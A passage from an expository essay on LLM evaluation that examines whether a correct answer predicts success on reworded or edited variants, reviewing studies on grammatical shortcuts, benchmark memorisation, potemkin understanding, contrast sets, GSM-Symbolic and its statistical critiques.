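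To test this under controlled conditions, Shaib and colleagues took pairs of facts from Wikipedia, such as Paris and France, and sorted them by relation, such as country, occupation or genre. They gave each relation its own sentence pattern. For countries, it was "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". They trained OLMo-2, a family of openly available models, on 21,606 such examples. They then changed the wording and had the model supply the last word of sentences that followed either the relation's own pattern or another relation's. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model, in the version trained to follow instructions.

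| Wording | Relation's own pattern | Another relation's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a new pattern | 84% | 50% |

Changing the grammatical pattern lowered accuracy much more than replacing words with their opposites did. But all the OLMo-2 models mostly failed on nonsense wordings like the Paris question, with accuracy between 7% and 28%, so the pattern alone seldom produced the right answer.

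The antonym result is also less striking than it looks. In the published example, the antonym version of the country sentence uses the phrase "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with", a double negative that means roughly the same as the original.

A more serious problem with the column for other patterns is that it can count sensible answers as errors. To avoid giving clues, Shaib and colleagues made every training sentence state only that two things were associated, so the model could tell which associated thing to name only from the sentence's pattern. In one test, the expected answer for the United Kingdom was London, but the sentence had the pattern for countries. The model answered "England", which was sensible given its training but counted as an error. The experiment shows that models readily learn a grammatical shortcut when the data contain one, but it doesn't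 show how often ordinary training data contain such shortcuts.

Shaib and colleagues also tested finished models, including GPT-4o, on tasks such as rating the mood of tweets. When GPT-4o had answered correctly with one wording of the instructions, it had a conditional accuracy of 69% after the researchers replaced some of the words with synonyms. With the other instruction patterns, its accuracy on the synonym versions was 36%, and the researchers attribute the gap to grammar. However, they had defined the other patterns as those with which the model got the item wrong, so it would probably have done worse on them whatever the cause. Separately, they call the GPT-4o results speculative because they could not confirm what data OpenAI had used for training.

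The researchers did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, but they hope to, Zewe reports in *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*. Marzyeh Ghassemi, the senior researcher, told Zewe that users who do not know how developers train models are unlikely to expect this kind of failure. This matters for the third premise because a user who does not know that a shortcut exists will not notice that an answer might depend on it.

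### Memorised answers

A model's training data may also have included the test question and its answer. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives direct evidence of this for some recent base models, which are models that developers have not yet trained to hold conversations. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it answered.

Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other questions from the same test. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, together with the reference solutions, and copied a misprint, "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. When the researchers marked every reproduced item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, taking it from first to last among four models. This correction can underestimate a model's ability, since a model may be able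 to solve a problem that it has also memorised.

A correct answer to a memorised question is not evidence of general ability. Suppose that in the invented example, the systems without the ability have memorised the original question and always get it right. They are then slightly more likely to answer it correctly than the able systems, which get it right 95% of the time. With equal numbers of each, the expected success rate on the variant is about 62% both before and after seeing a correct answer to the original.

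Memorisation can make a model ignore an edit to a task. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites an audit in which Kimi K3.1 sometimes stated grading rules that appeared only in a benchmark's hidden tests. When the auditors edited a task to contradict one of these rules, the model kept following the old rule. The paper also reports similar signs from its own research. One task asked for a tune to be harmonised in the style of Bach and set no limits on how high or low the voices could go. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi-K3.1-Pro gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check.

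The same researchers compared 89 programming tasks with versions in which the requirements or starting code had changed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Memorisation may explain some of these drops, but the changed tasks could also be harder.

Paraphrases offer a cleaner test. A model that has memorised a question's wording should do better on the original than on a paraphrase, while one with the skill should do equally well on both. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tested this on Llama-2 models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. Compared with a clean model, these models gained an extra 18.7 points on the original wording. Models trained only on the legitimate practice questions gained nothing.

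Xiao and Cheng then applied the test to 47 public models. The median gain was zero, and a second method confirmed an advantage in only 3 of 188 combinations of model and benchmark. Memorised wording therefore seems to explain few of these models' correct answers. However, most of the models date from 2023 and 2024, and the ERNIE result shows that some newer ones are much worse.

The comparison with a clean model is essential because a paraphrase can be harder than the original for every model. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases than on the originals. The method also misses models that have memorised the paraphrases, which Xiao and Cheng could detect only by using newly written questions.

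New questions reduce memorisation, but they don't rule out shortcuts. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could fill in missing parts of existing test questions far more often than missing parts of new ones. But *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) describes questions that are new in every detail and still follow a pattern so common in the training data that the model skips the intended reasoning. In such cases, memorisation and shortcuts are hard to tell apart.

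### Answers that are right only some of the time

Models usually generate words partly at random, so a model can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. In a test in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models each did five letter-counting problems 100 times. Without reasoning first, they were right 80.3% of the time overall. Two Claude models made no mistakes, so the other four averaged about 70%.

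Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly, and the same chance with a paraphrase. Someone who tries each once will see a right answer followed by a wrong one 16% of the time, even though the rewording makes no difference. To blame the rewording, a tester has to ask both versions repeatedly and show that the original fails less often. A user who asks once and gets a right answer cannot tell whether the model always gets the question right or does so 70% of the time.

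### Tests made for people

An exam covers a tiny part of a subject, yet a good result convinces examiners that the student understands the rest. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that this inference works because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will expose the mistake.

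They formalize this using the set *X* of all texts relevant to a concept, such as possible haikus and possible definitions of a haiku. An interpretation is a function *f* that labels each text valid or invalid, and *f*\* is the correct one. *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone is a minimal set of texts *S* such that any *f* in *F*ₕ that agrees with *f*\* on all of *S* must be *f*\*. A person who labels every text in the keystone correctly therefore understands the concept.

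Language models may have other interpretations, which form a set *F*ₗ. If a model agrees with *f*\* on the keystone but not everywhere else, Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the villages that were only facades. They conclude that a test made for people is valid for models if *F*ₗ = *F*ₕ, meaning that models misunderstand in the same ways as people. A weaker condition is enough, because models need not make every human mistake as long as they make no others.

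In the main experiment, the researchers used a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to recognise examples of the concepts, write examples that met extra conditions, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote a line that did not rhyme, and then recognised the mistake.

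The reported potemkin rates, which measure failures after a correct definition, are 0.55 for recognising examples, 0.40 for writing them and 0.40 for editing them. Guessing would get half of the recognition questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate for that task to make 1 mean "no better than chance". The models got about 28% of those questions wrong. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that doubling makes the numbers look bigger, but it wrongly halves all three rates when only the first had been doubled.

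The post's better objection is that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. If so, a definition is not a keystone even for people, and the experiment has no human results to test this. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they chose them by hand. They also tried a stricter keystone, which required several correct recognition answers as well as the definition, but this only modestly improved the models' results on further questions.

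Some tasks also required more than understanding the concept. In game theory, a model might have to invent a payoff table in which a player chooses one action with a given probability at equilibrium. A student who understood equilibria could still get the arithmetic wrong. Gemini 2.0 failed every game-theory writing task but only 18% of those on psychological bias.

A second experiment doesn't need human results. The researchers asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked the same model which it had written. A model that contradicts itself must have been wrong at least once. The rate of contradiction varied greatly between models. After undoing the doubling used in the reported scores, it was 32% for GPT-4o and less than 2% for o3-mini, a reasoning model.

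In a third experiment, models answered new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, then graded their own answers. The grades were wrong 31% of the time, and 33% for o3-mini. Mancoridis and colleagues call the result a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the experiment does not detect when a model approves its own wrong answer. But some of the answers contained a subtle error that the model had inserted on request, and people who understand a subject also miss subtle errors.

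These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and applying a definition is a bigger step than answering a paraphrase. The rates therefore don't show how often current models fail on small variants. But the formal argument doesn't depend on these rates. It is about what must be true for an exam result to mean the same for a model as for a person.

### Slips and missing abilities

A system may have a general ability and still fail on a variant of a question it answered correctly. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) distinguish performance, how well a system does on a task, from competence, its capacity to do well under ideal conditions. For example, a nervous student may fail an exam despite knowing the subject. Millière and Rathkopf describe three factors that can similarly make a model fail despite its competence.

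A model can have an ability and still fail a test of it because the test makes an extra, unrelated demand. To find out whether a model is sensitive to grammar, for example, a tester can ask it whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better English. Comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences often gives better results, because the model doesn't have to make an explicit judgement. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes treating those probabilities as the model's competence and its replies to prompts as its performance.

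Another cause of failure is too little computation. In the letter-counting test, accuracy rose from 80.3% to 99.3% when the models reasoned at length before answering. This is evidence against a claim by the critic Katzir, quoted in *Prompting is not a substitute*, that extra time does not help language models.

The last is interference between two methods inside the same model. Small networks trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face, can learn a general method and still make mistakes because answers they memorised earlier interfere with it.

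People make such mistakes too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say two, though the Ark was Noah's. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with a riddle in which a boy's father dies in a crash and a surgeon says of the injured boy, "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have given that answer even when the riddle says that the mother died. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks whether it is fair to overlook such errors in people and count them against models.

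The same error can reasonably count for more against a model than against a person, but only while the model's abilities are in doubt. In the invented example, suppose someone gets the original right and the variant wrong. If the initial chance that they had the general ability was 95%, it is still 68% after the failure, so the error was probably a slip. If the initial chance was 50%, it is now only 10%. A model with a long record of success on variants of the same kind should get the same benefit of the doubt as a person.

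A tester can get better evidence by keeping the variant and changing the conditions. If more reasoning time or a simpler answer format removes the failure, it was probably a slip. The tester can also check separately any extra skill the variant requires. For example, if a puzzle requires counting, the tester can check that the model can count before attributing its errors to poor reasoning. Success on at least one paraphrase can also suggest that the model has the knowledge.

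The errors are informative too. A model that keeps giving the old surgeon riddle's answer to changed versions is probably recalling it, whereas scattered errors look more like slips. But resemblance to human errors is a poor guide. Studdiford and Lupyan (2025), in *Wrong for the Right Reason?*, questioned models and people about everyday situations. The models were sometimes right for the wrong reason, and some of their worst mistakes came from misjudging the situation much as people do. Millière and Rathkopf think the most direct way to find the cause is to examine a model's internal workings.

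A dispute over letter puzzles shows how changing the conditions can help to test for a general ability. Models had done well on puzzles such as "a b c d becomes a b c e, so what does i j k l become?" In *Response* (2023), Damian Hodel and Jevin West shuffled the alphabet to make the puzzles less like anything in the training data. In an alphabet that starts x y l k w b f z t n, "x y l k" becomes "x y l w", so "b f z t" should become "b f z n". GPT-3 did badly, which suggested that it had been repeating memorized answers.

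Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in a list, which models at the time did poorly. They found that people beat GPT-4 on these puzzles but did not beat a version that could write and run code. That version used code to find the letters' positions and worked out the analogies itself.

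Counting may not be the whole explanation, because Webb and colleagues told the plain GPT-4 to give only its answer, while the version that could run code could also reason in writing. Either way, GPT-4 could solve the analogies under better conditions, so its earlier failures did not show that it lacked the ability.

Whether that counts as having the ability depends partly on how narrowly one defines it, a difficulty that Grzankowski and colleagues also raise. A user deciding whether to trust the next answer doesn't need to settle this. The user needs to know how often the system succeeds under the conditions in which they will use it, and a model that needs code to solve shuffled puzzles will keep failing them wherever it can't run code. The cause of a failure matters more to someone trying to fix it, because extra time or a tool can prevent a slip but may not help if the model never had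 the ability.

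## Variants that call for a different answer

Variants that change the correct answer expose systems that ignore the edited words, and testers used them long before chatbots. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) traces the challenge to an example from Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen, but replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes it mean the demonstrators.

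In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of sentence pairs called Winograd schemas. The two sentences in a pair are nearly identical, but changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. The tester picks one sentence at random from each pair and asks what the pronoun refers to. A program that ignored the changed word, for example by always choosing the nearest noun, would give the same answer for both sentences and be wrong about one of them, so it would do no better than guessing.

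When researchers held the challenge in 2016, no program did much better than chance. By 2019, several programs scored above 90%. Kocijan and colleagues, one of whom wrote most of the original sentences, concluded that success on the test does not, after all, show that a program has common sense.

The test also uses only one sentence from each pair, so it doesn't measure how often a program that gets one sentence right also gets the other right. Scoring both would distinguish programs much more clearly. For example, a program that ignored the changed word would get 50% of the sentences right, but never both sentences in a pair.

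### How a contrast set works

The contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues apply this stricter scoring to existing benchmarks. The procedure has five steps:

1. The benchmark's makers list the abilities that it should test.
2. They pick an item from the test questions.
3. An expert makes one or more small edits that change the correct answer, without looking at any model's output.
4. The model answers the original and every edited version.
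5. The set counts as correct only if all of those answers are correct.

The task in the IMDb benchmark is to decide whether a film review is positive or negative. In one negative review, the writer was "extremely tolerant" and felt "quite sick by the end". An expert made the review positive by changing "tolerant" to "amused" and "sick" to "happy", leaving nearly everything else the same.

The edits are small so that any accidental clues to the answer stay in place. In DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic, for example, the most common answer to "How many" questions is 2, and questions about the order of two events usually mention them in the same order as the passage. If an expert swaps the dates of the two events, the wording still suggests the old answer, and a model that relies on the wording will now be wrong.

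Gardner and colleagues describe what a contrast set samples as the local decision boundary. This is the neighbourhood defined earlier, with the correct answers added:

{(*x′*, *y′*) | *d*(*x*, *x′*) < ε},

that is, every close neighbour *x′* of the item *x*, paired with its correct answer *y′*. The word "boundary" usually means the line where one answer gives way to another, and labelling all the points on both sides fixes where that line runs.

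A contrast set *C*(*x*) is any sample from this collection, usually chosen so that *y′* differs from the original answer *y*. The model passes a set if its answer *ŷ* to *x′* equals *y′* for every pair in *C*(*x*). Its contrast consistency is the share of sets it passes. The published scores also require a correct answer to the original, which makes them the same as all-versions accuracy.

A model that fails a set makes at least one error near the original item, but a model that passes may still make errors there, because the experts wrote only a few of the many possible variants.

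### What a correct original was worth in 2020

Gardner and colleagues wrote contrast sets for ten benchmarks and tested one leading model of the time on each. Each model had been trained for a single task. The table shows five of the results, with the model's conditional accuracy in the last column.

| Benchmark and task | Originals | Edited items | Every version | Edited items after a correct original |
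|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: is a film review positive? | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% | about 83% |
| PERSPECTRUM: does an argument support a claim? | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% | about 87% |
| DROP: questions about numbers and events in a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0% | – |
| MC-TACO: which answers about time are plausible? | 38.0% | 14.0% | 8.0% | about 21% |
| Parsing: which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% | 27% |

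Gardner and colleagues did not report the last column, but the other columns determine it when each original has exactly one edited version. For IMDb, the model got the original right for 93.8% of the reviews and both versions right for 77.8%, so it got the edited version right for about 83% (77.8/93.8) of the reviews whose original it got right. DROP has no figure in the last column because some of its originals have several edited versions and because its first two scores give partial credit.

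The model judged 84.2% of all the edited IMDb reviews correctly. Knowing that it had judged the original review correctly gave an observer almost no additional reason to trust its answer on the edited version.

This calculation is approximate, because the score on the originals may come from a wider set of reviews. It can't come from exactly the same reviews and the same run as the other scores. The model got only the edited version right in 84.2 − 77.8 = 6.4% of the pairs, so it must have failed at least 6.4% of the originals, but a score of 93.8% means it failed only 6.2%. The PERSPECTRUM and MC-TACO figures may have a similar mismatch.

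The parsing figure is exact, because the scores come from the same 150 sentences and their edited versions. In "The clerics demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". In "The clerics demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The percentages convert into these counts:

| | Edited sentence right | Edited sentence wrong |
|---|---|---|
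| Original right | 26 | 71 |
| Original wrong | 43 | 10 |

The parser was more likely to get an edited sentence right if it had got the original wrong. It got 43 of 53 edited sentences right (81%) after a wrong original, and 26 of 97 (27%) after a correct one. Gardner and colleagues explain that the parser had a fixed preference for attaching "with" to "demanded" or to "talks", and hardly used the rest of the phrase. Such a parser gets one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong, as this one did in 114 of the 150 pairs, despite having scored 95.7% on a standard parsing test.

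On MC-TACO, by contrast, a correct answer to the original question was weak evidence of success on the edited version, raising its probability from 14% to about 21%. The strength of this evidence therefore varied by task, and neither the score on the originals nor the drop on the edited items was enough to determine it.

### Questions that follow from an answer

A tester can also keep the original question and ask a second one whose answer follows from the answer to the first. Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh (2019), in *Are Red Roses Red?*, wrote a program that generates such questions and used it on two benchmarks, VQA, which asks about pictures, and SQuAD, which asks about paragraphs. One system that correctly counted one bird in a picture then answered no to "Is there 1 bird?", yes to "Are there 2 birds?" and no to "Are there any birds?"

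The researchers asked these follow-up questions only when the system had answered the original correctly, so their scores measure conditional accuracy directly. The table shows how three picture systems did on three kinds of yes-or-no question.

| Relation to the first answer | Example after "What room is this? Bathroom" | Correct answer | Conditional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the same thing | "Is this a bathroom?" | Yes | 73–81% |
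| Must be true if the first answer is | "Is there a bathroom in the picture?" | Yes | 87–92% |
| Can't be true if the first answer is | "Is this a kitchen?" | No | 42–50% |

The correct answer is yes in the first two rows and no in the third, so a tendency to say yes would produce much of this pattern. VQA's questions encourage that tendency, since answering yes to every question that begins "Do you see a" is right 87% of the time, according to earlier research that Ribeiro and colleagues cite.

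The systems did worst when the follow-up question overstated the correct count by one, as in "Are there 2 birds?" when there was only one. They got between 22% and 35% of these questions right, while random guessing would get 50%. A system with a special component for counting scored lowest. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the systems had learned to give numbers as answers but not to handle them in questions, since numbers appear in 12.3% of the benchmark's answers and only 0.3% of its questions.

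A program wrote the follow-up questions, so some might not have followed from the first answer. To check, the researchers showed people 100 first questions with their answers from each benchmark, without the picture or paragraph, and asked them the follow-ups. People answered at least 95% of the follow-ups, and 97% of those answers were correct. They mostly declined to answer unrelated questions about the same pictures or paragraphs.

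More accurate systems were not reliably more consistent. The four paragraph readers scored between 77.9 and 81.5 on SQuAD, but their conditional accuracy stayed between 71% and 73%. One of them correctly answered that Kublai Khan's son Zhenjin died in 1285, but when asked who died in 1285, it answered Kublai.

Ribeiro and colleagues then added follow-up questions generated by a program to the training data. The picture systems' conditional accuracy rose from about 73% to about 94% on new questions from the same program, but only from about 73% to about 77% on follow-up questions that people had written. The systems had mostly learned the program's patterns, so a developer who trains a system on one kind of variant can't assume that it will handle other kinds reliably.

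### New names and numbers in mathematics problems

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to chatbots. They turned 100 grade-school word problems from GSM8K into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times. New numbers usually change the answer, but the solution steps stay the same. The table shows how some of the 25 models they tested did on the 100 originals and on the 5,000 new versions.

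| Model | Originals | New versions |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% |

Most models did worse on the new versions. Scores stayed close to those on the originals when the researchers changed only the names, but fell more when they changed the numbers. The researchers thought that some models might have seen the original problems in training. They also proposed a much broader hypothesis, that language models imitate the reasoning steps in their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

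Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov disputed the statistics in their article *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025). A score on 100 questions is uncertain. If a model has a probability *p* of getting each question right, independently of the others, the number of correct answers has a variance of 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*). For *p* = 0.9, the standard deviation is three questions, so a model could easily score 87 on one set and 93 on the next. Allowing for this variation, 21 of the 25 models showed no significant difference between the original questions and the new versions. Three did significantly worse on the new versions and one did better. Across all the models, they found weak evidence of a decline.

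They also pointed out that the new numbers could be larger. In the one template that *GSM-Symbolic* prints in full, the original problem has a total of 62 toys, and the template draws that total from between 100 and 500. The critics estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three of the problem's sums right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers, and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That gap of 4.5 points is about three quarters of the model's 5.9-point drop. But it comes from a single template, and for another model, Llama3-8b-instruct, the same calculation gave a gap of only 0.8 points.

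Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper, where they checked the arithmetic in Gemma2-9b-it's written solutions. They found that 98.9% of the calculations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. If a problem takes four calculations and any error makes the answer wrong, this difference would lower the score by about 2.3 points, but the model's score fell by 7.9. Larger numbers therefore seem to explain some of this model's drop but not most of it, unless they also cause errors elsewhere in the solution.

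They accept that their results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions, but reject those assumptions. They care about conditional accuracy, P(*x* = true | *o* = true), which is the probability that a model gets a renamed problem *x* right given that it got the original *o* right. They argue that this should be 1 for a true reasoner, and that if it got the original wrong, its probability of getting the renamed problem right should be 0, because renaming does not change the mathematics. Gemma2-9b did not meet this standard.

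Mirzadeh and colleagues are right about which quantity matters, and they concede that people vary a little, but their standard is still too strict. A pupil who makes a careless mistake once in 50 problems would not meet it, and a pupil who gets the original problem wrong could meet it only by getting every renamed copy wrong too.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, improved on both analyses by running 20 of the models again and comparing each problem with its own new versions. In their statistical model,

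log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁*V* + *u*,

where *V* is 0 for an original and 1 for a new version, and *u* is the difficulty of the template that both share. If β₁ is clearly below zero, the model does worse on new versions of the same problem. The earlier critics had no results for individual problems, so they could not make this comparison.

By this method, performance changed significantly for 8 of the 20 models, compared with about one expected by chance. Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the new versions contain larger numbers overall. When they added a term for the size of the numbers in each problem, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight. However, a non-significant result does not rule out a drop, because there were only 100 originals to compare with.

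The eight models also seemed to fail for different reasons. Phi-2 no longer did significantly worse on the new versions when it could write a short program to do the arithmetic, which suggests that it had set up the problems correctly and then miscalculated. Gemma-2b recovered when the worked examples in its prompt listed the known quantities before the solution, so it may have been mixing up what each number referred to. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which the researchers found no explanation other than patterns learned from training data.

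*GSM-Symbolic* therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one it states. Some small models of 2023 and 2024 did worse when the numbers changed, partly because the numbers were larger. The paper is poor evidence that language models in general cannot reason, and the scores of the best models in its table hardly changed.

### Are the edited questions simply harder?

Anyone would do worse on edited questions if the edits made them harder. Gardner and colleagues checked for this on four benchmarks by answering questions themselves, using at least 100 originals and one edited version of each. Nobody answered questions they had edited. The table compares the change in their scores with the change in the models' scores.

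| Benchmark | People, original to edited | Change for people | Change for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.3 to 93.9 | −0.4 | −9.6 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 91.5 to 90.3 | −1.2 | −4.6 |
| ROPES | 76.0 to 73.0 | −3.0 | −15.2 |
| Quoref | 95.2 to 88.4 | −6.8 | −15.1 |

Added difficulty explains very little of the drop on IMDb, but it could explain nearly half of the drop on Quoref, which tests whether a reader can tell whom a passage refers to. The people tested were language researchers who knew the tests' purpose, so ordinary readers might have found the edits harder.

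There are no human scores for DROP, the dataset where scores fell most, and some of its edits added reasoning steps. But the model did best on those edits. In a sample of 100, it scored 67.5 on questions with added steps, 53.2 on questions with a reversed meaning, such as "shortest" changed to "longest", and 47.3 on questions where the order of events had changed. If difficulty were the main cause of the fall, the model should have scored lowest on the questions with added steps.

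Difficulty also fails to explain scores below chance. If yes-or-no questions are too hard for a system, its score should move towards 50%, but the picture systems got as few as 22% of the "one more bird" questions right, so something was steering them towards the wrong answer. Difficulty doesn't explain the parser's results either. Harder sentences would lower its score on all of them, but would not make it fail mostly on sentences whose originals it had got right.

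The objection is much stronger against the hard edits in *MATH-Perturb*, which Huang and colleagues meant to require more advanced mathematics. All 18 models they tested did worse on the problems edited this way.

Even so, some errors come from overlooking the edit. One original problem asks for all integers *n* for which ⌊*n*²/4⌋ − ⌊*n*/2⌋² = 2, where the brackets mean rounding down. The edited version replaces the divisors 4 and 2 with 9 and 3, and asks only for the smallest such *n*, which is 10. OpenAI's o1-mini answered correctly in 15 of 20 attempts. In the other five, it did the difficult part but then gave every solution it had found, as the original problem asked, instead of the smallest.

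Huang and colleagues also showed models the original problem and its solution before the hard edit. This helped with many problems the models had failed, but it also made them fail many they had solved without help, and most models gained less than five points overall. These new failures must have come from following the example too closely, since a solved example doesn't make a problem harder. Something similar could happen in an ordinary chat, where the first question and answer are still in the conversation when the user asks the second.

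*GSM-Symbolic* includes a test that makes problems visibly harder by adding conditions. In one basic problem, about the cost of a phone call, the rate falls after ten minutes. A harder version adds a second rate cut and a discount on large bills. On problems with two added conditions, Gemma2-9b-it's score fell from 79.1% to 41.8% and GPT-4o's from 94.9% to 88.0%, while o1-preview scored 94.0%, slightly more than on the basic problems. Critics in ICLR Blogposts point out that every extra step is another chance to make a mistake. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete four steps correctly 81% of the time and eight steps 66% of the time, even if it understands the problem perfectly.

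### Where the failures have shrunk

By 2024, the best models had almost none of these failures on grade-school problems with new names and numbers. GPT-4o scored 95.0% on the original problems and 94.9% on the new versions. By the formula for the range of conditional accuracy, it must have solved the new versions of at least 94.6% of the problems it had solved in their original form. For Gemma2-9b-it, the same formula gives a range of 76% to 91%.

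The simple edits to competition problems in *MATH-Perturb* give a similar result. When o1-mini had solved the original problem, it got at least 94.7% of the simple edits right. Huang and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier study of older models, which found that scores fell by 58 to 80% when the numbers in such problems changed. On the hard edits, o1-mini was right somewhere between 77% and 83% of the time, again counting only problems whose originals it had solved. A correct answer had become good evidence that the model could use the same method again, but weaker evidence that it could solve a variant where that method no longer worked.

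The most widely quoted result of *GSM-Symbolic* concerns irrelevant text, which should leave the answer unchanged. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of the kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted those five from the total. When problems included irrelevant details like this, GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.1% and o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%.

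*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated this test with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The original researchers had not released their modified problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. The models' scores again fell sharply. GPT-5.5 then removed every problem in which the added text might reasonably affect the answer. On the remaining 117, scores fell by no more than two points, which could be chance.

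According to the post, the models had been making sensible guesses about ambiguous questions. That is probably true of some questions. If a problem mentions that three of a player's baskets later turned out to be worth two points instead of three, a careful reader might well adjust the total. But a language model filtered out the ambiguous problems, and it may have removed the ones that mislead language models. For example, it removed a problem that mentions last month's price as well as the current one, though most people would find that problem clear enough. When a second model did the filtering, it kept 36% of the problems instead of 12%, and the drop was still close to zero. This makes the conclusion more credible, though a check by people would be better evidence.

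In early 2026, language models still often failed questions that look like familiar ones but have a different answer. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 such questions. In one, a rental car is due back at an agency just across the street, and the user asks whether to walk or drive. People usually walk such a short distance, but the user has to drive to return the car. The table gives each model's accuracy and the share of questions it got right in every run.

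| Model | Accuracy | Right in every run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with extended thinking | 80.3% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5.4, with extended thinking | 74.0% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4o | 39.7% | 27.0% |

These failures have also become much rarer, with GPT-5.4 scoring 31 points higher than GPT-4o. On the five questions of the rental-car type, GPT-4o was never right, while Claude Opus 4.6 was right 73% of the time. Extra thinking time added only about three points overall and lowered scores on some kinds of question.

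Tang didn't pair the questions in *BrainBench* with ordinary versions, so it doesn't measure how often a model answers the ordinary question correctly but fails the variant. Asking the same models about returning a library book across the street would show whether they can handle the familiar case. Tang also chose the types of question from known failures, so the scores are weak evidence of how often models get such questions wrong in normal use.

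Tang also did not test people. The paper describes the questions as trivially easy for them, but some may not be. In one, a boat needs repairs, the repair dock is 100 metres away, and the choice is whether to walk or sail there. The expected answer is to sail, but a cautious owner might walk over first to ask whether the boat is safe to move. The reliability figures are also uncertain. Tang reports ten runs of each question, but the totals of 300 answers per model imply three, and a model is more likely to be right three times in a row than ten.

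Newer models still do worse when an edit changes what a longer task requires. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found this with altered programming tasks, although those tasks may also have been harder than the originals.

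## Variants that should leave the answer unchanged

Researchers were measuring the effects of rewording before most people had used a chatbot. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) asked BERT and similar models to complete sentences such as "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on", which both call for the name of a television channel. They collected 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact. The larger version of BERT got 48.1% of the facts right with the standard pattern, but only 29.5% were right with every pattern. Formatting can also affect accuracy. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, cite a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues in which trivial formatting changes moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

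### Right answers that score as wrong

Some of these swings come from the scoring rather than the model. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks and put each question into 12 templates. The templates changed the instructions and layout, for example by labelling the options with numbers instead of letters, but not the question itself.

Many earlier studies scored multiple-choice questions by taking the option to which the model assigned the highest probability, without reading its reply. A chat model often begins its reply with words other than one of the options, so these probabilities can be a poor guide to what it would answer. For open questions, a program searched the reply for the reference answer and could miss a correct answer that was worded differently.

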